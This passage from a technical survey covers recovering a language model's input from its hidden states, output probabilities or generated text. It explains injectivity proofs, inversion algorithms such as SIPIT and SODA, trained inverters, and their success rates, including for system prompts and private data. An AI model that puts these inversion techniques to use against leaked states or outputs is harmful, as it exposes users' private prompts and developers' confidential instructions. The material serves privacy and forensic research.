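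Other experiments suggest that models often store less than their state could hold. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small linear-attention models to memorise pairs of tokens and return the second when shown the first. The models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With 4,096 possible answers, that is 12 bits per pair, or roughly 0.4 bits per number. This is far below the counting bound, but still amounts to a lot of text. A single layer of the size used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens.

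Ordinary language training didn't produce anything like this. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared linear-attention models of about 340 million parameters with a similar standard-attention model. They looked at rare tokens on their second appearance, at least 512 tokens after the first and following the same word. On average, the standard model gave the correct token 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear models did. When the preceding word was different, the gap was at most a factor of 1.2. Extra training on recall narrowed the long-distance gap without changing the size of the state.

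In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found one reason for such failures in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read a name, then a phone book, and had to return that person's number. Because the name came first, they needed to keep only one entry, yet they did poorly on long phone books. Placing a marker word before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy. Without the marker, the model's internal vectors took about ten layers to show clearly that an entry was relevant, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

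To test this explanation, Yarden and colleagues changed only the gates on the phone number's tokens. Increasing them brought accuracy close to 100%, so the state had room for the number. Reducing them brought accuracy close to zero. Searching the final state for a forgotten entry would therefore often reveal little, because the model had hardly written the entry there.

A recurrent state can also contain things that never appeared in the text. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) examined Mamba-2 as it processed a question about which U.S. state the Space Needle is in. The prompt never mentioned Seattle, but "Seattle" was the top-ranked word the researchers could read from one layer's recurrent state from the end of the word "Needle" to the last token.

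## Transformer hidden states and the prompts behind them

In a Mamba layer, each new token can displace older information, while a transformer's cache keeps its old rows and adds a new one. But the engineer saved only the last vector, so she needs to know how much of the text that vector still determines.

### A memory that grows with the text

At each layer, the newest token computes a query vector and compares it with the stored key of every token so far, including its own. Each comparison gives a score z, and the model averages the stored values using the weights

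w(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(k))

where the sum runs over all tokens up to the newest. A token's age doesn't appear in this formula, although many models build position into the scores. In a text of 200 tokens with equal scores, each token gets a weight of 0.5%. If the first token's score is 10 higher than the others, it gets 99%. A forget gate, by contrast, shrinks an old value at every step.

Differences between the caches of two runs can't shrink over time. Suppose two runs begin with different tokens and then receive the same text. The first row of the cache differs between the runs, and that difference is exactly as large after 200 steps as after one. A model can lose this difference only by discarding old rows.

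A transformer computes each last vector using the whole cache, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply from one last vector to the next. Although these vectors have a fixed size, a later one can contain more information about the first token than an earlier one did. In a recurrent state, by contrast, that information fades step by step.

### Why different prompts almost never share a state

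Nikolaou and colleagues proved that if a transformer starts from randomly drawn weights and is trained for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, no two prompts within the length limit give the same last vector. This makes the map from prompts to last vectors injective.

A toy model with a single weight w shows how the proof works. Suppose prompt A leads to the state w² and prompt B leads to the state w + 2.

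1. *The gap is a smooth function of the weights.* Embeddings, attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions are all *real-analytic*, which means that near any point they equal a convergent power series. Combinations of such functions are also real-analytic, so the squared distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights. In the toy model, the difference between the states is w² − w − 2.
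2. *A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.* The toy difference is zero only at w = 2 and w = −1. With billions of weights, the zeros form a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing on it.
3. *The gap isn't zero everywhere.* The proof needs just one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the embeddings. Otherwise, they make one attention head look almost entirely at the first position where the prompts differ. In the toy model, w = 0 gives states of 0 and 2.
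4. *The number of prompts is finite.* GPT-2-small accepts about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different prompts. That is a finite number, and finitely many sets with no volume still have no volume together.
5. *Training preserves the result.* A step of gradient descent moves every possible setting of the weights to a new one. Almost everywhere this movement is locally invertible, so it can stretch or bend a region but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume. The trained weights therefore still have no chance of landing on a collision.

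Training can nevertheless bring the weights very close to a collision. Suppose it minimises (w − 2)²/2, which pulls w towards the collision at w = 2. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves the distance to 2. From a start of 3, w reaches about 2.000001 after 20 steps, and the states for A and B still differ by about 0.000003. A step size of 1 would send every starting weight to exactly 2 in one step. The theorem excludes this by requiring step sizes strictly between 0 and 1, but it sets no minimum gap between the states.

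### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Each block has at least one attention head, and the vocabulary and prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a kink at zero.
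- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps, on any choice of batches.
- All calculations use exact real numbers.

The smoothness condition matters because ReLU, which is not smooth, can give different prompts the same state. If it turned two prompts into max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), both states would be zero for every negative w, which could be half the weights the developer might draw. Someone can also deliberately make two prompts share a state, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

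Real training breaks some of these conditions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to other smooth training methods, including the widely used Adam optimiser. But the extended proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are common. On a real computer the weights can take only finitely many values, so arguments about volume no longer strictly apply. The theorem therefore describes an idealised transformer, and researchers have to test real ones.

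### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection. They compared the last vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
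|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

All of these distances are far above the collision threshold of one millionth. The GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models tested had no collisions either.

Von Strauss found that the distances between prompts' hidden states grow with depth mostly because the vectors themselves get longer. After dividing by the vectors' average length, the separation between prompts stayed roughly the same from layer to layer.

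Two random web pages are an easy test because they differ in nearly every word. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose last vectors were closest to those of other prompts and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared about 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. But the tests cover a negligible fraction of all possible prompts, and none was designed specifically to find long prompts that are nearly identical.

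### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

If every prompt produces different hidden states, someone who obtains the states can look for the prompt that produced them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT to do this. It requires the model's weights and the hidden state at *every* position in one layer.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and suppose the hidden prompt is "a b". The attacker has two leaked states, (0.2, 0.9) for the first position and (0.3, 0.2) for the second. She runs the model on each candidate:

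| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| b | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| c | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.5) |

Suppose a model has a three-token vocabulary and someone has its leaked hidden states for a prompt. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so she tries each token there and finds that only *a* reproduces it. She then keeps *a*, tries each token after it, and finds that only *b* gives the second leaked state. This takes at most three trials per position. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2-small, the same search takes at most about a million trials, out of about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

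SIPIT also works with slightly inaccurate states. The two closest candidates at position 1 are b and c, which are 0.36 apart. If the leaked state is off by less than half that distance (0.18), the nearest candidate is the right one.

SIPIT uses the leaked state to decide which tokens to try first. It starts with a guess at the unknown token's input vector, adjusts the guess to bring the predicted state closer to the leaked one, and first tries the tokens whose input vectors are nearest to it. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2-small's states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour per prompt. In versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in four bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

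### Gradient-based inversion

SIPIT checks real tokens throughout its search. Słowikowski and Majewski's *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studied what happens if the search delays this check. It also used GPT-2-small's last-layer states at every position. For each token, an optimiser adjusted a free input vector until the predicted state matched the leaked one or the optimiser ran out of steps. The program then tested the real tokens closest to that vector, nearest first, and kept the first that reproduced the leaked state. If none did, it kept the nearest.

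They used the first ten tokens of documents from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Text | Maximum steps per token | Maximum candidates | Prompts tested | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

The improvement came largely from testing more candidates, up to a fifth of the vocabulary in the last row. Most failures therefore occurred because the search had not tested the correct token, not because two tokens gave the same state. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a shared test set and was 27 to 47 times faster.

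The program most often failed to recover "the", commas, "and" and "of". Their input vectors are in a crowded part of the embedding space, where a tiny error makes the wrong token the nearest. Names, technical terms and digits have more isolated vectors, and the program recovered them more reliably. This is bad for privacy, because the sensitive words are the easiest to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may also be easier to recover than ordinary prose, but they didn't test this.

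An attacker can check a recovered prompt without seeing the original text by running the recovered tokens through the model. A correct prompt reproduces the leaked states almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten billion times larger than for a correct recovery.

These tests used short English prompts and one small model. Longer prompts would be harder for this method, since one wrong token disturbs everything after it. A 97.5% success rate on ten tokens would fall to about 60% on 200 tokens even if every token were equally easy to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski found that later tokens were harder to recover.

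### When only the last vector remains

The engineer can't use either method, because she has no states from earlier positions. With only the last vector, a wrong second token generally gives a mismatch even if the first token is correct, so she can't confirm any token until she has guessed all the others. In GPT-2-small, two unknown tokens have 2.5 billion possible combinations, and three have 127 trillion. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that an exhaustive search would find the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

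A trained decoder can recover part of the text without a search. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert a model's vector for the last token into inputs for a second language model, which then reconstructed the text. They scored the token overlap between the reconstruction and the original from 0 to 1, ignoring order. Scores for 16-token Wikipedia passages ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the models. When they trained the system on vectors paired with unrelated texts, performance fell sharply, so the decoder wasn't just producing typical Wikipedia sentences.

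The score fell with length, from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. The reconstructions preserved the general topic better than the wording. One original sentence was about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, but the reconstruction changed these details to 14 films and the 80th awards. An investigator could easily mistake such wrong details for evidence.

A better decoder might recover more of the prompt. But Zhao and colleagues took most of their vectors from layers well before the last, and in Llama-3.1-8B, recovery worked best around layers 10 to 15 of 32. The engineer might therefore recover less from her final-layer vector.

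### Distinct prompts with nearly identical states

An earlier result seems to contradict the injectivity theorem. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last vectors for some pairs of prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The prompts in each pair are identical except that one has an extra copy of the last token at the end. The proof assumes that the effect of position on attention fades with distance.

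This happens because attention averages the tokens' stored values. Suppose one token has a stored value of 0 and is followed by many copies of a token with a stored value of 1, all weighted equally. After 50 copies, the average is 50/51, or 0.98039. After 51 copies, it is 51/52, or 0.98077. The gap shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of copies but never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic, prompts that differ by one copy always have different states.

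Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart. Both averages round to 0.98046875 in this format, so no later calculation on that number alone can distinguish the prompts.

Barbero and colleagues saw the same trend in Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the 1s in a string of 1s and compared its last-layer states with and without an extra 1. After about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of the model's precision. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a similar test in which the model had to copy a string of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

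Barbero and colleagues also describe a more general loss of sensitivity, which they call *over-squashing*. An earlier token can influence the last vector by many routes, because its information can move to a later position at one layer and to another at the next. In a 12-layer model, a token four places before the last has 1,365 routes, while the last token has only one, through its own position at every layer. They derive an upper limit on each token's influence by adding up the attention weights along all its routes. The limit treats attention weights as independent of the input, so it indicates a tendency, not the exact loss for a particular prompt.

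One of their tests of Gemini 1.5 fits this tendency. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a single zero, the model began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. But a hint to check carefully, which didn't reveal the answer, also helped. At least some of the errors therefore came from how the model used the text, so a wrong answer doesn't show that its states had merged.

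Averaging can also make states more alike as a model gets deeper, an effect called rank collapse. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) shows that rank collapse is a stronger condition than the one Barbero and colleagues studied, and notes that it really occurs only in linear systems.

### How rounding creates collisions

The two theorems are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for prompts up to a fixed maximum length, every gap between the hidden states of different prompts is greater than zero. Some of these gaps can still approach zero as the length grows, as Barbero and colleagues show. Telling two prompts apart in practice requires a gap larger than the error in the recorded state.

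Rounding the weights tests this only indirectly, because it produces a slightly different model that can still compute its states precisely. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models in four or eight bits and again found no collisions. The smallest distances between last-layer states were 1.5 to 5 times as large as before rounding.

Von Strauss instead rounded the states after running Llama 3 and Qwen models normally on passages from 100,000 web texts and film reviews. The rounding reduced each number in the saved last-token states to eight or four bits. No prompts collided before rounding or with eight bits. With four bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in its deeper layers. The rounding was fairly crude because the largest number in a layer set the spacing for all the others, and a more careful method might produce fewer collisions.

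A simple condition guarantees that rounding won't merge any of a given set of prompts. If the smallest gap between their states is m and each state has d numbers, the rounding step must be smaller than

m / √d

The smallest last-layer gap in the table for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620, and each of its states has 4,096 numbers. A step below about 0.0097 would therefore keep all the prompts in that test distinct. A larger step might also be safe, but the condition does not guarantee it.

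Longer prompts leave less room for error. In von Strauss's tests, the pairs of states least sensitive to changes in the text differed even less per changed token as the prompts got longer. Barbero and colleagues' analysis predicts this trend, although no two sampled prompts produced the same state without rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a method fails to recover a prompt. This is true of exact states in their idealised model, but it can't be true of every stored vector, because the counting bound forces some full-length prompts in GPT-2-small to share the same vector. The tests suggest that such collisions are very rare for ordinary texts at the precision models normally use. However, the last vector may no longer distinguish long, repetitive texts that differ by a single token.

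### From the prompt to earlier hidden states

An investigator who has the whole prompt and the weights can run the model forward to get the hidden states at every token and layer, apart from small rounding differences. An attacker who recovers a prompt from one layer's states can therefore get the states at all the other layers too.

Recomputing earlier states from the prompt works even though individual layers aren't reversible. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) give the same result. The theorem applies only to states that come from prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that this step can be undone for arbitrary vectors. If someone altered a hidden state during the run, the final vector may not correspond to any prompt, and recomputing from the text would give the wrong earlier states.

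The engineer has the text of the last 200 steps, but the state just before them also depends on everything the model read earlier. If she finds that earlier text, she can compute the missing state with a single forward run. Otherwise, she would have to recover the text from the last vector, and no efficient method is guaranteed to work.

She may be able to narrow the possibilities. Suppose the company gave the model one of 100 known task descriptions that night, and everything else the model read is in her log. She can run the model on each description followed by the logged text, and compare the result with the saved vector. If every two results differ by more than twice her largest possible error, at most one description can match. The matching run also gives her the state from 200 steps earlier, so she doesn't need to reverse any steps.

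## What output probabilities and generated text give away

Someone who has only a language model's output would first have to work back to the final hidden state to recover earlier ones. The model normalises the final state, multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, converts the logits into probabilities and then picks a token. The full set of probabilities usually determines almost the whole final state, but a single token reveals very little about it.

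### From probabilities back to the final state

Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). The original length no longer affects the output, except very slightly through a small constant that prevents division by zero. Some models also subtract the vector's mean. Later stages can't restore what normalisation removes, so h here means the normalised state, which has D numbers.

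The model then multiplies h by the *unembedding matrix* W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. In GPT-2-small, this turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, which therefore can't vary independently. A matrix of logits from any number of prompts has rank at most D, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck and have mostly studied it as a limit on the predictions a model can make. For an investigator, this means nearly all of the 50,257 values are redundant.

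The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so softmax removes the overall level of the logits but keeps the differences between them. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use these differences to recover the state. They pick a reference token r and take logarithms, which makes the denominator cancel:

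ln p(i) − ln p(r) = z(i) − z(r) = (w(i) − w(r)) · h

Here w(i) is row i of W. Each token gives one linear equation in h, and D independent equations determine it. Suppose the state is (1, 2) and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability minus that of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.090 | −2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.245 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | 0 |

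Row A minus row C is (0, −1), so −h2 = −2 and h2 = 2. Row B minus row C is (−1, 0), so −h1 = −1 and h1 = 1. An outsider who doesn't know W still gets the pair (−2, −1), which is the state multiplied by a fixed but unknown matrix. She has recovered the state *up to a linear map*. Different states give different pairs, so the pair contains the same information as the state.

For the probabilities to determine h, the differences between the rows of W must have rank D. W can have full column rank, meaning that its D columns are independent, without meeting this condition. With the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), for example, the columns are independent, but h1 adds the same amount to all three logits, so softmax removes it. Some tokens also have nearly dependent rows, so Nazir and colleagues use a random set of D + 100 tokens, which is still a small part of the vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo,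 they estimate that about 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities would be enough.

Normalisation also lets an investigator check which model produced a set of probabilities. Normalised states lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) showed that log-probabilities from one model lie far closer to its own ellipse than to another's, even when the other model is an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Fitting the ellipse to many outputs could tell an outsider more about the unknown linear map. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with 64 numbers in its state. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of D, so a state of 4,096 numbers would take about 70 billion times as long.

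### Directions that hardly affect the output

Even when the equations are independent, they may be badly conditioned. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the 768 singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero from around the 755th onward. About a dozen directions of the state therefore hardly affect the logits.

Other models are better conditioned. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports the unembedding's singular values in ten models, excluding the components that normalisation and softmax remove. Only the two Qwen3 models had any near-zero values, two in one and three in the other. In all ten models, the typical singular value among the weakest 5% of directions was 56% to 64% of the typical value across all directions. With precise log-probabilities,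 an investigator could recover most of these weak directions nearly as well as the rest.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a direction can matter inside the model even if it barely affects the output. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes an example that Nicola Cancedda found in 2024. The hidden state at a text's first token lies almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions, where it can attract attention from later tokens without disturbing the predictions.

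In GPT-2, some neurons write almost exclusively to the near-zero directions. This lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, which changes how confident the prediction is. Every normalised state has the same total length, so an investigator who has recovered the visible part can use Pythagoras's theorem to calculate the length of the hidden part, but not its direction.

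A change that has little effect on the logits can still change the text. Xu replaced the part of the final state in the weakest 5% of directions with its average value, and compared this with equally large changes in random directions. The changes in weak directions moved the logits less, yet they changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. The leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" in a sentence about pouring milk, differ a lot along the weak directions, but most of the vocabulary does not. An average over all tokens therefore understates how much these directions matter.

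### When the observer gets a short list or a single token

A provider may report only the most probable tokens. If the state has 4,096 numbers, the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens give 19 linear equations. They also give the total probability of all the other tokens, which adds one more constraint and leaves 4,076 dimensions of the state undetermined. The ranking limits the state further, because no other token can be more probable than the top 20. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) shows that a formula with two parameters can approximately fill in the rest of the ranked list. But the formula estimates the probability of the hundredth token without identifying the token, so it adds no equations for the state.

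With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so an observer who sees only the text learns which logit was largest. In the three-token example, an observer who sees C can infer only that h1 and h2 are both positive.

Sampled tokens reveal even less. Unless a filter excludes unlikely tokens, every state gives every token a nonzero probability, so a sampled token can't rule out any state and only makes some more likely than others. Fisher information measures how much one sampled token helps to estimate the state along a given direction. It equals the variance of the logit changes along that direction, with each token weighted by its probability. In the example, the engineer would need about 56,000 independent samples from the same state to estimate h1 to within 0.01, but an ordinary run gives her only one before the state changes. If the model is almost certain of its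 next token, the variance is close to zero and even that sample provides almost no information.

### Recovering prompts from several steps of output

Incomplete evidence about the state may still identify the prompt, because there are only finitely many prompts. In an idealised transformer, different prompts almost always lead to different final states. Unless the output layer removes that difference, one full set of probabilities should match only one prompt, although finding that prompt is much harder.

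Nazir and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call an inverter, to recover the prompt. The inverter receives the compressed probabilities described above for each generated token and guesses the prompt from the whole sequence. They trained it on about two million instructions and the resulting outputs. The table shows how often it recovered the exact prompt from Llama 2 Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters.

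| Generation steps observed | Prompts similar to the training data | Code prompts | Prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The best earlier methods recovered 23.4% of the prompts similar to the training data and 16.9% of the code prompts. For the last row, Nazir and colleagues used the inverter trained on 32 steps, which still improved when given more steps.

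Later steps help because a response tends to reflect different parts of the prompt at different points. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" only after the model had generated "fear". Other words became recoverable after less obviously related ones. For instance, "felt" appeared in the guess after the model generated "have". Unlike in the contracting linear model, a later state can reveal a part of the prompt that barely affected the first state, because a transformer reads from its whole cache at every step.

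Some of the improvement may also come from the response echoing the prompt later on, which gives the inverter information it may already have had in a form that is much easier to use. A single full set of probabilities may already identify the prompt, but only through tiny differences that a trained network can't interpret.

Further outputs eventually add less information. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices in which each row contains a prompt's logits after many different continuations. These matrices were close to low rank. For OLMo-7B, the singular values fell as a power law, at a rate that would make the hundredth about a twelfth of the first. This suggests that later outputs increasingly repeat what earlier ones revealed, although weaker differences between prompts continue to appear.

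How much a model echoes its prompt depends on its training, and developers train chat models not to repeat their instructions word for word. Given 32 steps of output, an inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 35.4% of the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from the original Llama 2, but 9.9% from the chat version. System messages, the instructions that a developer places before a user's text, were even harder to recover. For Llama 2 Chat, the guesses scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for token overlap on two collections of system messages, compared with 89 on the prompts similar to the training data.

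### Searching for the input with the model's weights

An investigator with the model's weights can test candidate inputs instead of relying on a trained inverter. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method called SODA. It represents each position in the unknown input as a weighted mixture of all tokens and adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to the observed one. At each step, it also checks whether the highest-weighted tokens reproduce that output. The user must specify the input's length.

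In the main test, SODA received the full logits for a single output token from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. It recovered 79.5% of 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens, while the best existing method recovered 19.7%. Natural text was easier, with 95.7% recovery for children's stories and 87.6% for Reddit comments.

Skapars and colleagues also varied the evidence, using inputs of at most three random tokens and a shorter search:

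| Logits known per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The top 100 logits from one output token give at most 100 equations for a state of 768 numbers, so they can't determine the state. But they were enough to recover 91.8% of the inputs, because the inputs had at most three tokens and 47 bits are enough to identify any such input.

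In the bottom row, recovery falls from 99.9% to 94.1% as the number of output tokens rises. Extra output can't remove information about the input, so this drop must come from the search, which had a fixed number of steps.

### Why longer inputs are harder to recover

SODA's success falls steeply with length, though not as fast as the number of possible inputs grows. These results are for random inputs and the full logits of one output token:

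| Input length (tokens) | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2-small | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 42.4% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 29.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Parameter count alone doesn't explain why some models are harder to invert than others. GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was about as easy to invert as GPT-2-small, while a Qwen model a third the size of GPT-2-XL was harder. The Qwen models have about three times as many tokens in their vocabulary as the GPT-2 models.

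Słowikowski and Majewski did far better than SODA on ten-token prompts from GPT-2-small, but they had the hidden state at every position, while SODA used only one output to find all ten tokens together. SODA's inputs were also random tokens instead of web text, but that probably explains only part of the gap. SODA recovered the first and last tokens more often than those in the middle. The last token may be easier because it strongly affects the next prediction, but Skapars and colleagues couldn't explain why the first is easier too.

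With 100 restarts, SODA recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens. A more realistic test used 5,000 inputs of 15 to 24 tokens containing synthetic personal data. SODA recovered none of these inputs exactly, though it placed 139 of about 20,300 private tokens correctly.

Length is a problem for trained inverters too, because a single wrong token spoils an exact match.

### Why a matching output may come from the wrong input

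An input that reproduces the observed text is good evidence only if few other inputs would also reproduce it. When GPT-2 generates one token with greedy decoding, an average of 2.5 billion three-token inputs lead to each token in its vocabulary.

In Skapars and colleagues' tests with short random inputs, 98.2% of the inputs that reproduced a single output token were wrong. The figure fell to 48.8% with ten output tokens, 15.0% with 25 and zero with 50. Fifty tokens were therefore enough to identify these very short inputs, but the search method, SODA, found a match for only 16.5% of them. Knowing just the top two logits eliminated false matches even with a single output token. Longer inputs have many more possible alternatives, so an investigator would need more output to reach the same certainty.

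Some ambiguity arises because different questions can have the same answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". The output probabilities may differ between the two, but an observer who has only the text can't tell which question the user asked.

A prompt that makes no sense to a person can also reproduce a model's behaviour. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes an optimiser that found garbled strings of tokens that models responded to much as they did to ordinary prompts. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt from 100 responses. Its guesses were readable, but the garbled prompts matched the original behaviour more closely. Responses to the garbled and original prompts were similar but not identical, which is consistent with different prompts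 having different hidden states.

### Recovering the wording or only the meaning

Many text-only methods recover what a prompt was about but not its wording. Researchers often measure this with *cosine similarity*, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings. The scores here are out of 100.

Ye and colleagues' method, Inv²A, trains an encoder to convert a response into vectors, which the target model decodes into a prompt. It works from text but requires the model's weights. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the weights. The researchers had the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, reversed these texts, and trained a new model on them to predict each previous token. Given a response, this model predicts the prompt backwards, starting with its last token. They then fine-tuned it on 400 real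 prompts.

The table compares both methods with Output2prompt, an earlier text-only method, on the same prompts in each pair of rows.

| Prompts | Method | Exact-match score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts, Llama 2 Chat | Inv²A | 10.43 | 82 |
| User prompts, Llama 2 Chat | Output2prompt | 3.99 | 77 |
| System prompts, Llama 2 Chat | Inv²A | 0.40 | 93 |
| System prompts, Llama 2 Chat | Output2prompt | 0 | 91 |
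| User prompts, Qwen3-0.6B Chat | PTP | 64.77 | 86 |
| User prompts, Qwen3-0.6B Chat | Output2prompt | 25.44 | 89 |

The exact-match scores for Qwen3 probably don't measure the same thing as the others. Suhail and colleagues describe their score as a strict match, but they tested only 100 prompts, so the percentage of prompts recovered in full should be a whole number. A score of 64.77 looks more like an average of how many tokens were right in each prompt, so it can't show that PTP outperforms Inv²A or approaches SODA's results with logits. PTP's performance also depends heavily on the target model. On responses from Llama 2 Chat, its exact-match score fell to 17, while its cosine similarity was still 84.

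A guess at a system prompt can be close in meaning even when its wording differs. Inv²A used responses to eight different questions for each prompt and recovered only two of 500 prompts exactly. Yet GPT-4o, used to judge similarity, gave its guesses an average of 94 out of 100. Such a guess might be enough for someone who wants to copy a system prompt's function.

For an investigation, a missing detail can matter more than the general meaning. In one of Suhail and colleagues' examples, the user asked about a pattern in option prices and wanted a simple trading strategy with code. The reconstruction included requests for a brief explanation and for how to use the pattern in trading, but not the request for code. An engineer relying on it to find out why a model had written a program would draw the wrong conclusion.

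High similarity scores can also make weak results look better than they are. In Skapars and colleagues' text-only tests with random inputs, a method that recovered no inputs scored 61.5 for cosine similarity. Nazir and colleagues left out this measure because earlier methods already scored so high on it.

A paraphrase could show the engineer roughly what task the model had received. But running the model on it would produce the hidden states for the paraphrase, which might differ from those in the original run in the way she was investigating.

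## Complete transcripts, hidden inputs and repeated rewriting

With the weights and a log of every token the model read or wrote, the engineer can compute the exact hidden states by running the model forward again. If she has only a paraphrase of the task instead of the log, the states she computes will be approximate.

### Running the model forward again

Liu and colleagues treat the text window as the state. Under this definition, a complete log contains every earlier state, and an engineer only has to recompute the internal vectors.

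One pass over the whole log is enough to recompute the states. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that later tokens don't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the states for the first 1,000 tokens are the same whether the log stops there or continues for another 200. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, because the model can process recorded tokens in parallel.

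Contraction and rank loss don't matter here, because she isn't working backwards. Random sampling isn't a problem either, because the log records each sampled token.

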